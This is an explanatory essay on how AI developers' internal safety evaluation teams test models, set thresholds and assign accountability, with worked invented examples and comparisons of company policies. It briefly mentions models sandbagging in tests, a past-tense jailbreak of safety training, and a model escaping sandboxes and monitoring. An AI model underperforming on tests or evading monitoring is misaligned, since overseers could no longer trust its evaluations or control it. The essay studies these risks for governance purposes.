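# Accountability for Internal AI Safety Evaluation Teams

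## What an evaluation team judges and why it is hard to hold it to account

An internal AI safety evaluation team is a group of employees at an AI developer who test the company's new models for dangerous abilities and behaviour and judge whether the risk is acceptable. Developers including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published policies that link such tests to decisions about training and release. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes common practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. It lists the abilities of most concern as helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks, and doing AI research autonomously. Some developers also test whether a model deceives people or undermines their control over it.

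Outsiders can check little of this work before a model is released. Developers keep private much of what they know about a model's training data, problems during its development and its results on internal tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for policymakers, no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. How sound these decisions are therefore depends a good deal on the judgement of a few employees, and on whether anyone can hold them and the managers who act on their work accountable for its quality.

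### From a trained model to a conclusion about risk

Evaluators start with a threat model, often before the AI model has finished training. The threat model, which relevant experts help write, describes how someone could use the AI model to cause severe harm and which steps are hard today. For a biological attack, evaluators might identify laboratory skill as the step at which most novices fail, and so test whether the model can coach a novice through laboratory work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests developers' models from outside, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it could not turn test results into assessments of risk without rigorous risk modelling.

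Evaluators then run tests, which vary widely in the time and effort they take. The quickest compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, which takes days. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions, evaluators can infer that it adds little biological risk. A more thorough test targets one hard step in the threat model and typically takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. The most realistic tests simulate a large part of the threat. Evaluators might ask novices to carry out a harmless stand-in for the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much more often the assisted novices succeed. The Frontier Model Forum points out that even these tests can understate or overstate the risk. A small trial may miss a real effect, while participants in a well-run study get a clear goal,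 a laboratory and materials, none of which an attacker can count on.

How much ability a test reveals depends on how hard the evaluators try to draw it out, an effort they call elicitation. It includes rewording prompts, giving the model software tools, training it further on similar tasks and getting round the safeguards that make it refuse. Signatories of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the abilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Evaluators can also make it look stronger than it is if they tune their methods on the tasks they later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Models can also do worse in tests than elsewhere, which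 researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

Next the team compares its findings with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. When Anthropic revised its own policy in February 2026, it reported that these pre-set levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but it could not tell whether they had crossed it. The models passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly and easily, so it could not simply declare them safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous either. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards despite this uncertainty.

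When a model is over the threshold or near it, evaluators attack its safeguards to see what gets through. These safeguards include training that makes the model refuse, filters on what goes in and out, and limits on who gets access. Researchers have got past safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Evaluators need to test the complete product as well as the bare model because the two behave differently, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends this.

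At the end, the team has to judge residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. No test measures it directly. Finding no problem is weak evidence that none exists, since testers often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources.

### Result, judgement and decision

People often confuse three things that come out of safety evaluation. A test result is a measurement, such as how many tasks the model solved under given conditions. An evaluation judgement is a conclusion that someone draws from results and other evidence, such as "this model does not cross the threshold". A release decision is a choice about what to do, and the people who make it weigh commercial and other priorities alongside the risk.

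Suppose a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model can break into a simulated company network in at least 20% of attempts. The evaluators allow Model X, an invented example, 2 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so the cap limits how long it can work). Model X succeeds in 5% of attempts, and anyone who reruns the test will get about the same figure. The team concludes that Model X does not cross the policy's threshold. That judgement is wrong even though the 5% figure is correct, because Model X would have succeeded in 30% of attempts with 50 million tokens.

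AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) uses the same figures, 5% and 30%, to illustrate the problem. AISI and the security firm Irregular had found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when given a budget of 50 million tokens rather than 10 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which a serious attacker could easily afford. A follow-up that July, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measured cyber tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and estimated the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

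Evaluators cannot apply a standard correction for this. On a set of healthcare tasks, AISI found that every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. Someone has to check whether the score was still rising when the test stopped and decide what that implies.

Budgets are only one reason a team's judgement can differ from what a test result appears to show. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against industrial control systems, and the model could not complete it. The model had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of the exercise, so AISI did not conclude that it was poor at attacking industrial equipment.

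The decision to release a model involves people outside the evaluation team. The Frontier Model Forum describes an arrangement in which the people who conduct assessments are separate from those who decide, and a designated decision-maker formally accepts the residual risk. Developers adopt this arrangement in varying forms. The separation lets technical staff consider safety without direct pressure from the project. It also helps in working out afterwards who made a mistake. Suppose managers release Model X although it is above the threshold. They may have relied on the team's mistaken judgement that it was below, or the team may have correctly told them it was above, in which case the evaluators did their job. Outsiders who see only the release cannot tell which happened.

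However, managers cannot avoid responsibility just by citing the team's conclusion. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that decision-makers need to understand the evidence well enough to bear accountability for their decisions. They worry that haste is reducing scrutiny, and that safety documents written with AI can read coherently without reflecting any real human understanding.

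### Accountability, and two ways to be wrong

Here, an evaluator or manager is accountable for a judgement when they expect to have to justify it to someone who can impose consequences for it. The idea comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens described a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences. For an evaluator, the forum might be a manager, a board committee or an outside reviewer.

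Bovens counted rewards and informal harms, such as a damaged reputation, as consequences, along with punishments. Nobody has to impose consequences in a given case, but they must be possible. Otherwise, the actor is only supplying information. Transparency alone is also not enough. A developer that publishes 200 pages on a model's safety tests gives reviewers something to work with, but nobody has to defend those pages unless a specific person or body has the job of questioning them.

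An evaluation team can make two kinds of error. A miss, such as the conclusion about Model X, is a judgement that a model or safeguard was acceptable when it was not. A false alarm is a judgement that a model or safeguard was unacceptable when it was acceptable. Misses expose the public to harm. False alarms delay useful products, cost the developer money and, if frequent, lead managers to discount the team's warnings. Any fair assessment of evaluators has to count both errors, because a team could avoid every false alarm by approving everything or every miss by approving nothing.

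Outcome-based scoring grades evaluators on whether their judgements proved right, while process-based scoring grades them on how they reached those judgements, regardless of what happened afterwards. If the team stopped testing Model X at 2 million tokens without checking whether more would help, a process-based reviewer could fault its judgement the day the team made it. An outcome-based reviewer would have to wait for evidence that the model could do more than the team thought.

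Managers in many fields have argued over whether to hold people accountable for their process or their outcomes, as Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) describe in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. Those who favour process say it is unfair and inefficient to hold people responsible for outcomes beyond their control, since this rewards the lucky and punishes the unlucky. Those who favour outcomes reply that process rules can become empty ritual, with employees excusing poor results by saying they followed best practice. Most real systems combine the two. Laboratory experiments have tended to favour process, though Patil and colleagues doubt how well those experiments apply to real organisations.

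### Why these judgements resist scoring

Unlike weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether they were right, evaluators seldom find out whether their judgments were correct, partly because the harms that capability thresholds are meant to prevent are rare as well as severe. A team could miss a dangerous ability in several models in a row and see no disaster, because nobody both skilled and malicious happened to use it. The absence of disasters is therefore poor evidence of a team's skill, even over many releases.

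Harm may also come long after a model's launch. Attackers take time to learn what a model can do, and abilities that are too expensive to exploit at launch become affordable as computing gets cheaper. By then the evaluators may have changed jobs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are delayed, diffuse or hard to trace to their source. The same is very likely true of individual employees with annual performance reviews.

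When a developer holds a model back, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had been released. A false alarm and a life-saving warning therefore look alike, because no harm follows in either case. Later tests can sometimes show whether the model had the dangerous ability, but not whether anyone would have used it. Anthropic chose to add safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. That seems sensible, but the absence of harm afterwards similarly cannot show whether the safeguards were necessary.

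Responsibility is also hard to assign because many people contribute to an evaluation. For Model X, one person wrote the threat model, another chose the tasks, an engineer set the token cap to meet a deadline, a security expert interpreted the scores and a manager signed the summary. Each can truthfully say that their own part was reasonable given what the others handed them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that diffuse responsibility across teams can leave a company with no overall accountability. But singling out the engineer would be unjust if nobody had told them how much an attacker could afford to spend.

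The employer gains from a favourable answer. A finding that Model X is below the threshold lets the company ship it sooner and with fewer safeguards, whereas a delay for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The evaluators depend on the company for their salaries, computing power, access to the model and time. AISI lists freedom from such conflicts of interest as an advantage of outside testers. Inside the company, the managers best placed to hold evaluators to account often share its interest in releasing the model. These pressures can influence a result even if nobody lies. When the evidence is ambiguous, an evaluator has to choose between another week of elicitation and an all-clear today, knowing that the company would prefer the all-clear.

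## Who runs, challenges and decides an evaluation judgement

An evaluator who knows that the company would like an all-clear is easier to trust when a colleague is assigned to find fault with the conclusion and someone else has to sign off on the decision. Developers' published policies partly provide for this. They tend to state clearly which committee sees a report but are much vaguer about which person is accountable for it.

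### Owners, challengers and auditors

Banks and many other large companies divide risk management according to the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, publishes the standard version, which it revised in 2020. The first line is the people who run an activity and own its risks. The second line is specialists in fields such as risk and compliance, who advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal auditors, who check how well the first two are doing and report to the board so that managers cannot suppress their findings. The first line remains responsible for its risks even when the other lines do their jobs poorly. For example, if a bank's risk specialist fails to object to a bad loan, the banker who made the loan is still responsible for it.

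Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), and argued that it could expose risks nobody covers and help boards oversee managers. The executive who builds and ships Model X, perhaps the head of research, would own its risks. A risk officer or safety team outside that executive's control would challenge the executive, and internal auditors would tell the board whether the challenge was genuine.

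Evaluation teams do not fit neatly into this picture. They look like part of the owner's staff because they supply evidence that the head of research needs to ship a model, yet their conclusion can stop the model from shipping. Who sets their pay and priorities is probably the best guide to whom they work for. An evaluator who reports to the head of research works for the owner of the risk, whatever the company calls the team. If the team moves out of research, someone still needs to challenge its conclusions. The team that judged Model X stopped testing too early, and could have done so even if it had been wholly independent.

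Banks adopted the three lines model early, with discouraging results. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred, and risk and compliance staff lacked the standing to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. Senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Commission wanted regulators to be able to trace each important responsibility to a named person, and the UK has applied a regime based on that principle to senior bank managers since 2016. An AI developer can expect the same problems if it sets up three lines on paper but does not give the people who check the work enough standing to say no.

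The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) divides responsibility similarly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has declined to. Under Commitment 8, signatories must define who, at every level of the organisation, oversees the management of severe risks, owns those risks, supports and monitors the people who manage them, and gives the board assurance that the system works. Signatories must also give everyone in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

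The Code includes a safe harbour, a set of arrangements that count as meeting the requirement on responsibilities. Oversight falls to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body. Executives who run research or product development own the risks. At least one other executive, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors their work, which includes conducting risk assessments. Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance. Smaller companies can use simpler versions of these arrangements. Developers may comply in other ways, but the ban on one executive both building the models and monitoring their risks is unusually specific for this field.

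Commitment 8 assigns duties to roles and processes, so a developer could fully meet it and still be unable to say which person concluded that Model X was below the threshold.

### Six names for one judgement

The remedy takes little work. Before testing starts, the developer names, in writing, one person for each duty in each judgement that matters. The list for Model X might look like this, using invented people.

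| Duty | Person | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | Priya Nair, evaluation engineer | The 5% figure is accurate, and the summary states the cap of 2 million tokens |
| Concludes | Tomás Rivera, lead cyber evaluator | The claim that Model X does not cross the threshold |
| Challenges | Ingrid Holm, deputy risk officer, outside research | A serious search for reasons why that claim might be wrong |
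| Decides | Daniel Osei, chief executive | Releasing Model X and accepting the residual risk |
| Can overrule | Mei Tanaka, chair of the board's safety committee | Stopping or reversing the release if the case for it is weak |
| Is told | Ruth Adler, head of internal audit | Adding the decision to those that auditors may later check |

Many more people will contribute, and committees may discuss the matter at length, but the list only settles who has to explain what. Nair set the token cap to meet a deadline and stated it plainly, so Nair has little to answer for. Rivera has more to answer for, because Rivera drew a conclusion about Model X's ability from a test that stopped early. Holm could have asked whether the score was still rising at the cap, and a longer rerun would have taken few resources. If Holm never asked, that is a separate failure from Rivera's and needs a separate fix. It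 may have been reasonable for Osei to rely on both of them, unless the doubt was in the papers and Osei did not read them.

In a small company, one person might do both Nair's and Rivera's jobs. Holm cannot do either of them, and should not depend for promotion on anyone who wants the model released. Tanaka and Adler receive the same document, but Tanaka can stop the release, while Adler can only look into it. Policies often obscure this difference in authority by promising that the board will be "informed".

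Naming the person responsible for a judgement can also make that person a scapegoat. If Rivera had four days and no budget for longer runs, and had no right to ask for more time or money, the developer has made Rivera answerable for something Rivera could not change. The developer needs to let the person who writes the conclusion say "we cannot tell yet" and let the challenger ask for another week.

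### Anthropic's path

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fourth revision since the company rewrote the policy in February. Anthropic records its judgements about risk in risk reports, which it has committed to publish every three to six months.

Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then gathers comments from staff, particularly on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually consults trusted outsiders too. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own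 no shares in the company and elect a majority of its directors.

The best feature of this arrangement is that the criticism is included with the report. If a colleague had written that Model X's score was still rising when the test stopped, the chief executive would have received that comment before deciding and the board would have received it afterwards, so nobody could later claim that the doubt never left the evaluation team.

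The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after it has been made, though, and the policy gives them no vote on it. The exception is for what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. The company might conclude that AI systems like its own were imposing a high level of risk on the world, but argue that its next model would add little because competitors' models posed the same danger anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. The extra check is sensible here because every competing developer can make the same argument, and their executives are badly placed to judge it.

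Anthropic must publish a comparison with competitors whenever it relies even "partly" on marginal risk, but it needs the two approvals only when that argument plays a "major role". Somebody has to decide which applies, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about what the policy means. The officer is one of the two people whose decision the board would review, and therefore has a large say in whether the board reviews it.

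The policy also doesn't say how to resolve a disagreement between the two deciders. The officer has a separate duty to approve development and deployment decisions, which seems to give them a veto, but Anthropic does not call it one. Anthropic also doesn't state whom the officer reports to, which matters because an officer whose job depends on the chief executive would find a veto hard to use.

If Anthropic publicly releases a model between risk reports that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. The sequence of staff comments, joint approval and notice to the board applies to risk reports, but Anthropic sets out no equivalent for these separate analyses. Whether a model is "significantly more capable" is also an evaluation judgement, and the policy attributes it only to "we". If evaluators underestimated a model, as they did Model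 X, the company might see no need for a separate analysis.

Early versions of Anthropic's policy called for the board to approve evaluations in advance. Anthropic moved away from this in 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often. That seems right, since directors are poorly equipped to choose between cyber tests. The board still approves changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust.

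### OpenAI's path

OpenAI's main document is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated to a second version that April. Under it, a standing committee called the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, draws the conclusions from evaluations and does much of the work of challenging them. Evaluators run automated tests with pre-set scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, and compile the results in a report for the group. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory work by an outside evaluator.

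For a model over the threshold, staff write a further report on the safeguards and the risk that would remain. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

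This is clearer than most committee systems. The group's chair makes any final decision the group needs, so one person answers for its view, and one person above the group answers for the release. The weakness is that OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and all the members, for one-year terms that it may renew. It could decline to reappoint a member who keeps recommending delays, without giving a reason.

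The Framework states that leadership can also decide without the group, and that the group cannot "filibuster". The rule is defensible because an urgent danger may require a decision before the group can meet, and because an advisory body could otherwise gain an unintended veto by never finishing its work. But the rule is not limited to emergencies, so it would also allow a chief executive to bypass the group simply to avoid unwelcome advice.

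Model X shows where the process depends on one person's alertness. The report to the group should include any observations that affect how to read the results, and OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If the evaluators had noticed that the score was still rising, the group could have asked for a deeper study. Otherwise, the group would have seen a model far below the threshold and might have recommended no further action.

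OpenAI applied this system to its upcoming model, Astra, in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber abilities, the higher of the Framework's two levels, and that it was pausing some work. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold because, given the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model designated Critical for cyber abilities.

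OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on "cannot rule out" rather than waiting for proof. On paper, the Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the chief executive or a delegate decides what to do about it. OpenAI introduced its conclusion with "We now believe", which matters for accountability because "we" does not distinguish between them.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. A rewrite was under way by 18 August 2026, according to Constantin in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the April 2025 text appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. As with decisions about models, the group recommends changes to the Framework and leadership decides. At Anthropic, the board has to approve changes to the company's equivalent policy.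 Who approves changes matters most when a company rewrites a threshold while one of its models is near it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have different rules for lowering their safety requirements in response to competitors. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements as long as it publicly admits doing so, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy has no exact counterpart to the last condition. However, OpenAI's leadership can make the change under its ordinary procedure, while Anthropic's executives would need explicit approval from the board and the Trust.

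In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new document allocates responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where its directors oversee severe risks. The new document does not specify who decides on a release, which is set out in the 2025 Preparedness Framework.

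The section is useful because regulators need to know which legal entity to pursue. It does not identify an executive who monitors risk independently of research, which is the arrangement described in the Code's safe harbour. OpenAI calls the document a public summary, and a fuller version may well name someone.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the wider field

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model reached an early-warning level for a dangerous ability, the response plan went for approval to suitable governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or a Google-wide compliance council. The company revised the framework that September. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), research and product teams review the assessment of residual risk, with specialists from other fields where necessary.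 A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards.

Both arrangements place the decision at a senior level, but neither text identifies the individual who would have to explain a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI at least name an office, and anyone can look up who the chief executive is.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates developers' risk management, compared twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from practice in other safety-critical industries. Risk governance was one of four areas assessed, and its criteria included a named owner for each risk, an executive risk officer, an audit function independent of management and a board committee with oversight. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice among the twelve on every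 criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could close much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in use.

These scores grade written frameworks, and a developer's actual process might be better or worse than its framework. They are still informative about accountability, because it is hard to hold anyone to an unwritten duty. On independent audit, for example, Anthropic promises regular internal reviews and a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but neither its policy nor OpenAI's two frameworks set up internal auditors who answer to the board for the quality of safety judgements.

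### A central team or evaluators in every research group

All these paths begin with evaluators. A developer has to choose whether to keep them in one team or spread them among the groups that build the models.

A central team applies one standard to every model and remembers its past decisions. Its members can also compare notes and spot risks that come from a combination of capabilities. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI warns that a model good at both hacking and long independent work might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to track. A cyber specialist and an autonomy specialist in separate research groups could each report a moderate result and miss the combined risk. A central team also has a head who can answer for the whole assessment and whose success does not depend on any one model shipping. OpenAI used this design in the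 beta version of the Framework, in which a dedicated Preparedness team ran the evaluations, forecast risks and reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group.

Evaluators spread among research groups know the models better. A researcher who had watched Model X improve with every increase in its budget would have seen immediately that the cap was too low. Embedded evaluators can raise a problem during training, when changing course is fairly easy, while a central team may receive a finished model a few days before launch. They can also cover more of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes controls during research and internal use as well as at release, and a team that only evaluates models at release sees little of the earlier stages.

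OpenAI moved towards the second design in July 2026. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, and the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese, according to WIRED. In a memo to staff, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was training models much faster and release cycles had shortened. Chen argued publicly that safety work should be integrated with model development and have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions (Engadget, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026). According to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety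 organisation under a research leader.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk. Constantin relayed the report in The Next Web, in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and added that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cyber, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

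The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest. Both describe senior specialists handling separate risks, but they differ over whether those specialists still form a team, and outsiders cannot settle that from job titles. It would help to know whether anyone below Jain is responsible for combining the separate findings, and whether the specialists review one another's conclusions. If both are true, OpenAI has kept most of what a central team offers. If each specialist reports upwards alone, only Jain is in a position to notice that two moderate risks add up to a serious one.

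Jain's reporting line leads to Glaese, who is responsible for research as well as safety. The evaluators therefore answer to someone who also needs models finished.

Under the EU Code's safe harbour, the executive who monitors risk must have no responsibility for research. OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to someone else, and on paper the Safety Advisory Group is still outside the research reporting line. But a specialist who wants another week of testing now has to ask for it inside an organisation that is trying to release models faster.

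The two designs are easier to combine than they seem from the argument over them. Working closely with researchers helps mostly with running tests, while distance from them is mostly useful for drawing and challenging conclusions. A developer could therefore place Nair in a research group and have Rivera and Holm work outside it. Rivera would then depend on evidence that research staff helped to produce, but that is probably a smaller drawback than testing a model that nobody on the team understands.

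### How responsibility gets lost

Accountability is most easily lost when a committee decides. Suppose seven executives discuss Model X and the minutes record that the group was comfortable with release. If the release turns out to be a mistake, each of them can truthfully say they deferred to someone better informed. The bankers who hid behind collective decisions used the same defence. The solution is to have the committee discuss the decision and one member sign it, as the chair does for OpenAI's advisory group.

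Advisers can be blamed for decisions made above them. If Holm advises against release and Osei goes ahead, the company can truthfully announce that its risk staff reviewed the model. After an incident, people will ask what the risk staff were doing, and confidentiality may prevent Holm from answering. A copy of the advice in Holm's own words, dated before the decision, protects against this. OpenAI has committed to documenting its advisory group's reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information. A dated record is also evidence against an adviser who raised no objections but later claims to have had doubts.

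Overruling advice is a legitimate part of Osei's job. Holm might be raising a false alarm, or Osei might know of a safeguard that Holm does not. Without written reasons, nobody can distinguish a considered decision from a careless one, and Holm never learns whether the objection was mistaken or outweighed. OpenAI's 2026 framework includes a documented justification for accepting a risk, informed by the advisory group's recommendations, but no explicit duty to answer the group's objections. A short written reply to each objection, copied to the board's safety committee, would provide the missing reasons. Osei should also reply in this way when holding back a model that the evaluators had cleared.

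Responsibility can disappear in a reorganisation without anyone deciding to drop it. OpenAI's May 2026 framework lists the head of safety systems among those who may propose changes to it, and by July the person in that post was leaving. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left the same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Earlier in the year the company had broken up its mission alignment team, which promoted OpenAI's stated mission, and moved its seven members elsewhere, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Staff may struggle to keep track of commitments even without a reorganisation. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or who was working on it. When Rivera leaves, a named person has to take over the judgement on Model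 X and the job of reopening it if the evidence changes.

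## Writing the judgement down so that it can be checked later

Whoever takes over a colleague's judgement needs to know exactly what the colleague concluded, how sure they were and why. Memory is unreliable here because people who know how something turned out tend to believe they expected it, and an evaluator whose reputation is at stake has a further reason to misremember their doubts. The team therefore has to write down its judgement, with a date, before anyone knows whether it is right.

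An evaluation team also has to set its standard before it sees the results, because otherwise it can always choose a passing score that the model meets. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers state before testing, publicly or to a credible third party, which results would raise a model's risk level. Scientists in several fields adopted this practice, known as preregistration, after other researchers could not replicate many published findings.

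A decision record is a written account of one judgement, kept so that it can be checked later. It can be far shorter than the reports developers publish with their models, and a page or two is often enough.

### The record for Model X

Suppose the developer of Model X must also decide whether the model crosses its threshold for biological risk. The policy bases the threshold on a trial in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the core laboratory steps of an attack. A model crosses the threshold if novices who use it succeed at least 15 percentage points more often than novices who have only the internet. A full trial would take months, so Hana Sato, the lead biology evaluator, has to predict the result from quicker tests. The table compares Sato's record with what a hurried team might write.

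| Field | Decision record, 2 March | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | With its safeguards off, Model X would raise novices' success in a full trial by less than 15 points | Model X shows limited biological capability |
| Probability | 5% that Model X crosses the threshold | The risk is low |
| Threshold set in advance | 15 points, from the policy. On 9 February, before testing, the team agreed that a score below 50% on its troubleshooting test would count strongly against a crossing | Results were below levels of concern |
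| Evidence | 41% on 120 questions about failed experiments (human experts scored 63%). In a pilot, 2 of 12 novices succeeded with Model X and 2 of 12 without it | We ran a wide range of tests |
| Elicitation and its limits | Two evaluators, nine days, with web search and biology software. No extra training on laboratory tasks. No photographs, although the product accepts them | We followed industry practice |
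| Dissent | Luis Ortega, virologist, says 20%, because novices could photograph a failed experiment and ask what went wrong | The team discussed the results in depth |
| What would change the conclusion | A score of 50% or more with photographs or extra training, or an outside trial showing a rise of 15 points | We will monitor developments |
| Who decided | Sato concluded, Ingrid Holm challenged, Daniel Osei accepted the risk on 4 March | Leadership was comfortable with release |
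| Review date | 2 September, or within two weeks of any result listed above | We review our models regularly |

Suppose a government institute finishes a full trial in August, and the success rate was 22 points higher among novices who used Model X. Anyone with the record can see that Sato's judgement was a miss and can look for the cause. If photographs made the difference, Ortega was right and the team should have tested with them. If Sato had written the vague version, Sato could still defend every word of it, since 22 points might count as "limited" and nothing defines "low". But because nobody could show that version to be wrong, Sato would also get no credit if the trial found no effect.

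One miss does not show that Sato's probabilities are bad. If Sato gives a 5% chance to many such possibilities, about one in twenty should come true. Reviewers need a series of records to check this, and they can score the records with existing formulas.

Most of the effort goes into wording the claim so that it can be tested. "Model X is not dangerous" has no test, whereas Sato's claim is about a trial that somebody could run under stated conditions. The 5% is the strength of Sato's belief about that trial. It differs from the 5% success rate in the cyber tests, which was a measurement, and from the chance of an attack, which also depends on whether anyone tries and whether the safeguards hold. Osei might reasonably think that a one in twenty chance of being over the line is too high and add safeguards anyway. If Sato wrote only "low", Osei might not notice that there was a choice to make.

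Often, only scores on one side of a passing threshold support a firm conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice laboratory test on which human novices score 60%. A model that scores lower very probably can't give expert help with real laboratory work, which is harder than the test. A model that scores higher might or might not be able to, so the team would have to test it further. The record should state which inference the team is drawing.

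Small differences in how a team ran a test can matter as much as the score. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1, on a version of a virology test in which each question had a single right answer. SecureBio, the test's designer, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to pick out every right answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling and hidden a real improvement. OpenAI stated which version it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one, so this was hardly negligent. But anyone rereading the result now needs to know which version produced it.

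Dissent is most useful when the record includes the dissenter's name, reason and probability. Ortega's 20% lets a later reader compare Ortega's judgement with Sato's. Team members should each write down a probability before they hear anyone else's, because otherwise the junior members will tend to move their estimates towards Sato's.

Nobody should edit the record afterwards. If Sato's view changes in June, the new view goes in as a dated addition and the old one stays.

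### What "very low" allows a reader to check

Developers seldom attach numbers to their overall conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated four kinds of catastrophic risk. It rated sabotage by AI models and the production of known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", automated research "very low", and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary gave no probabilities for these ratings. Anthropic was more exact about the size of the harm it had in mind, prioritising forms of sabotage that could make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely.

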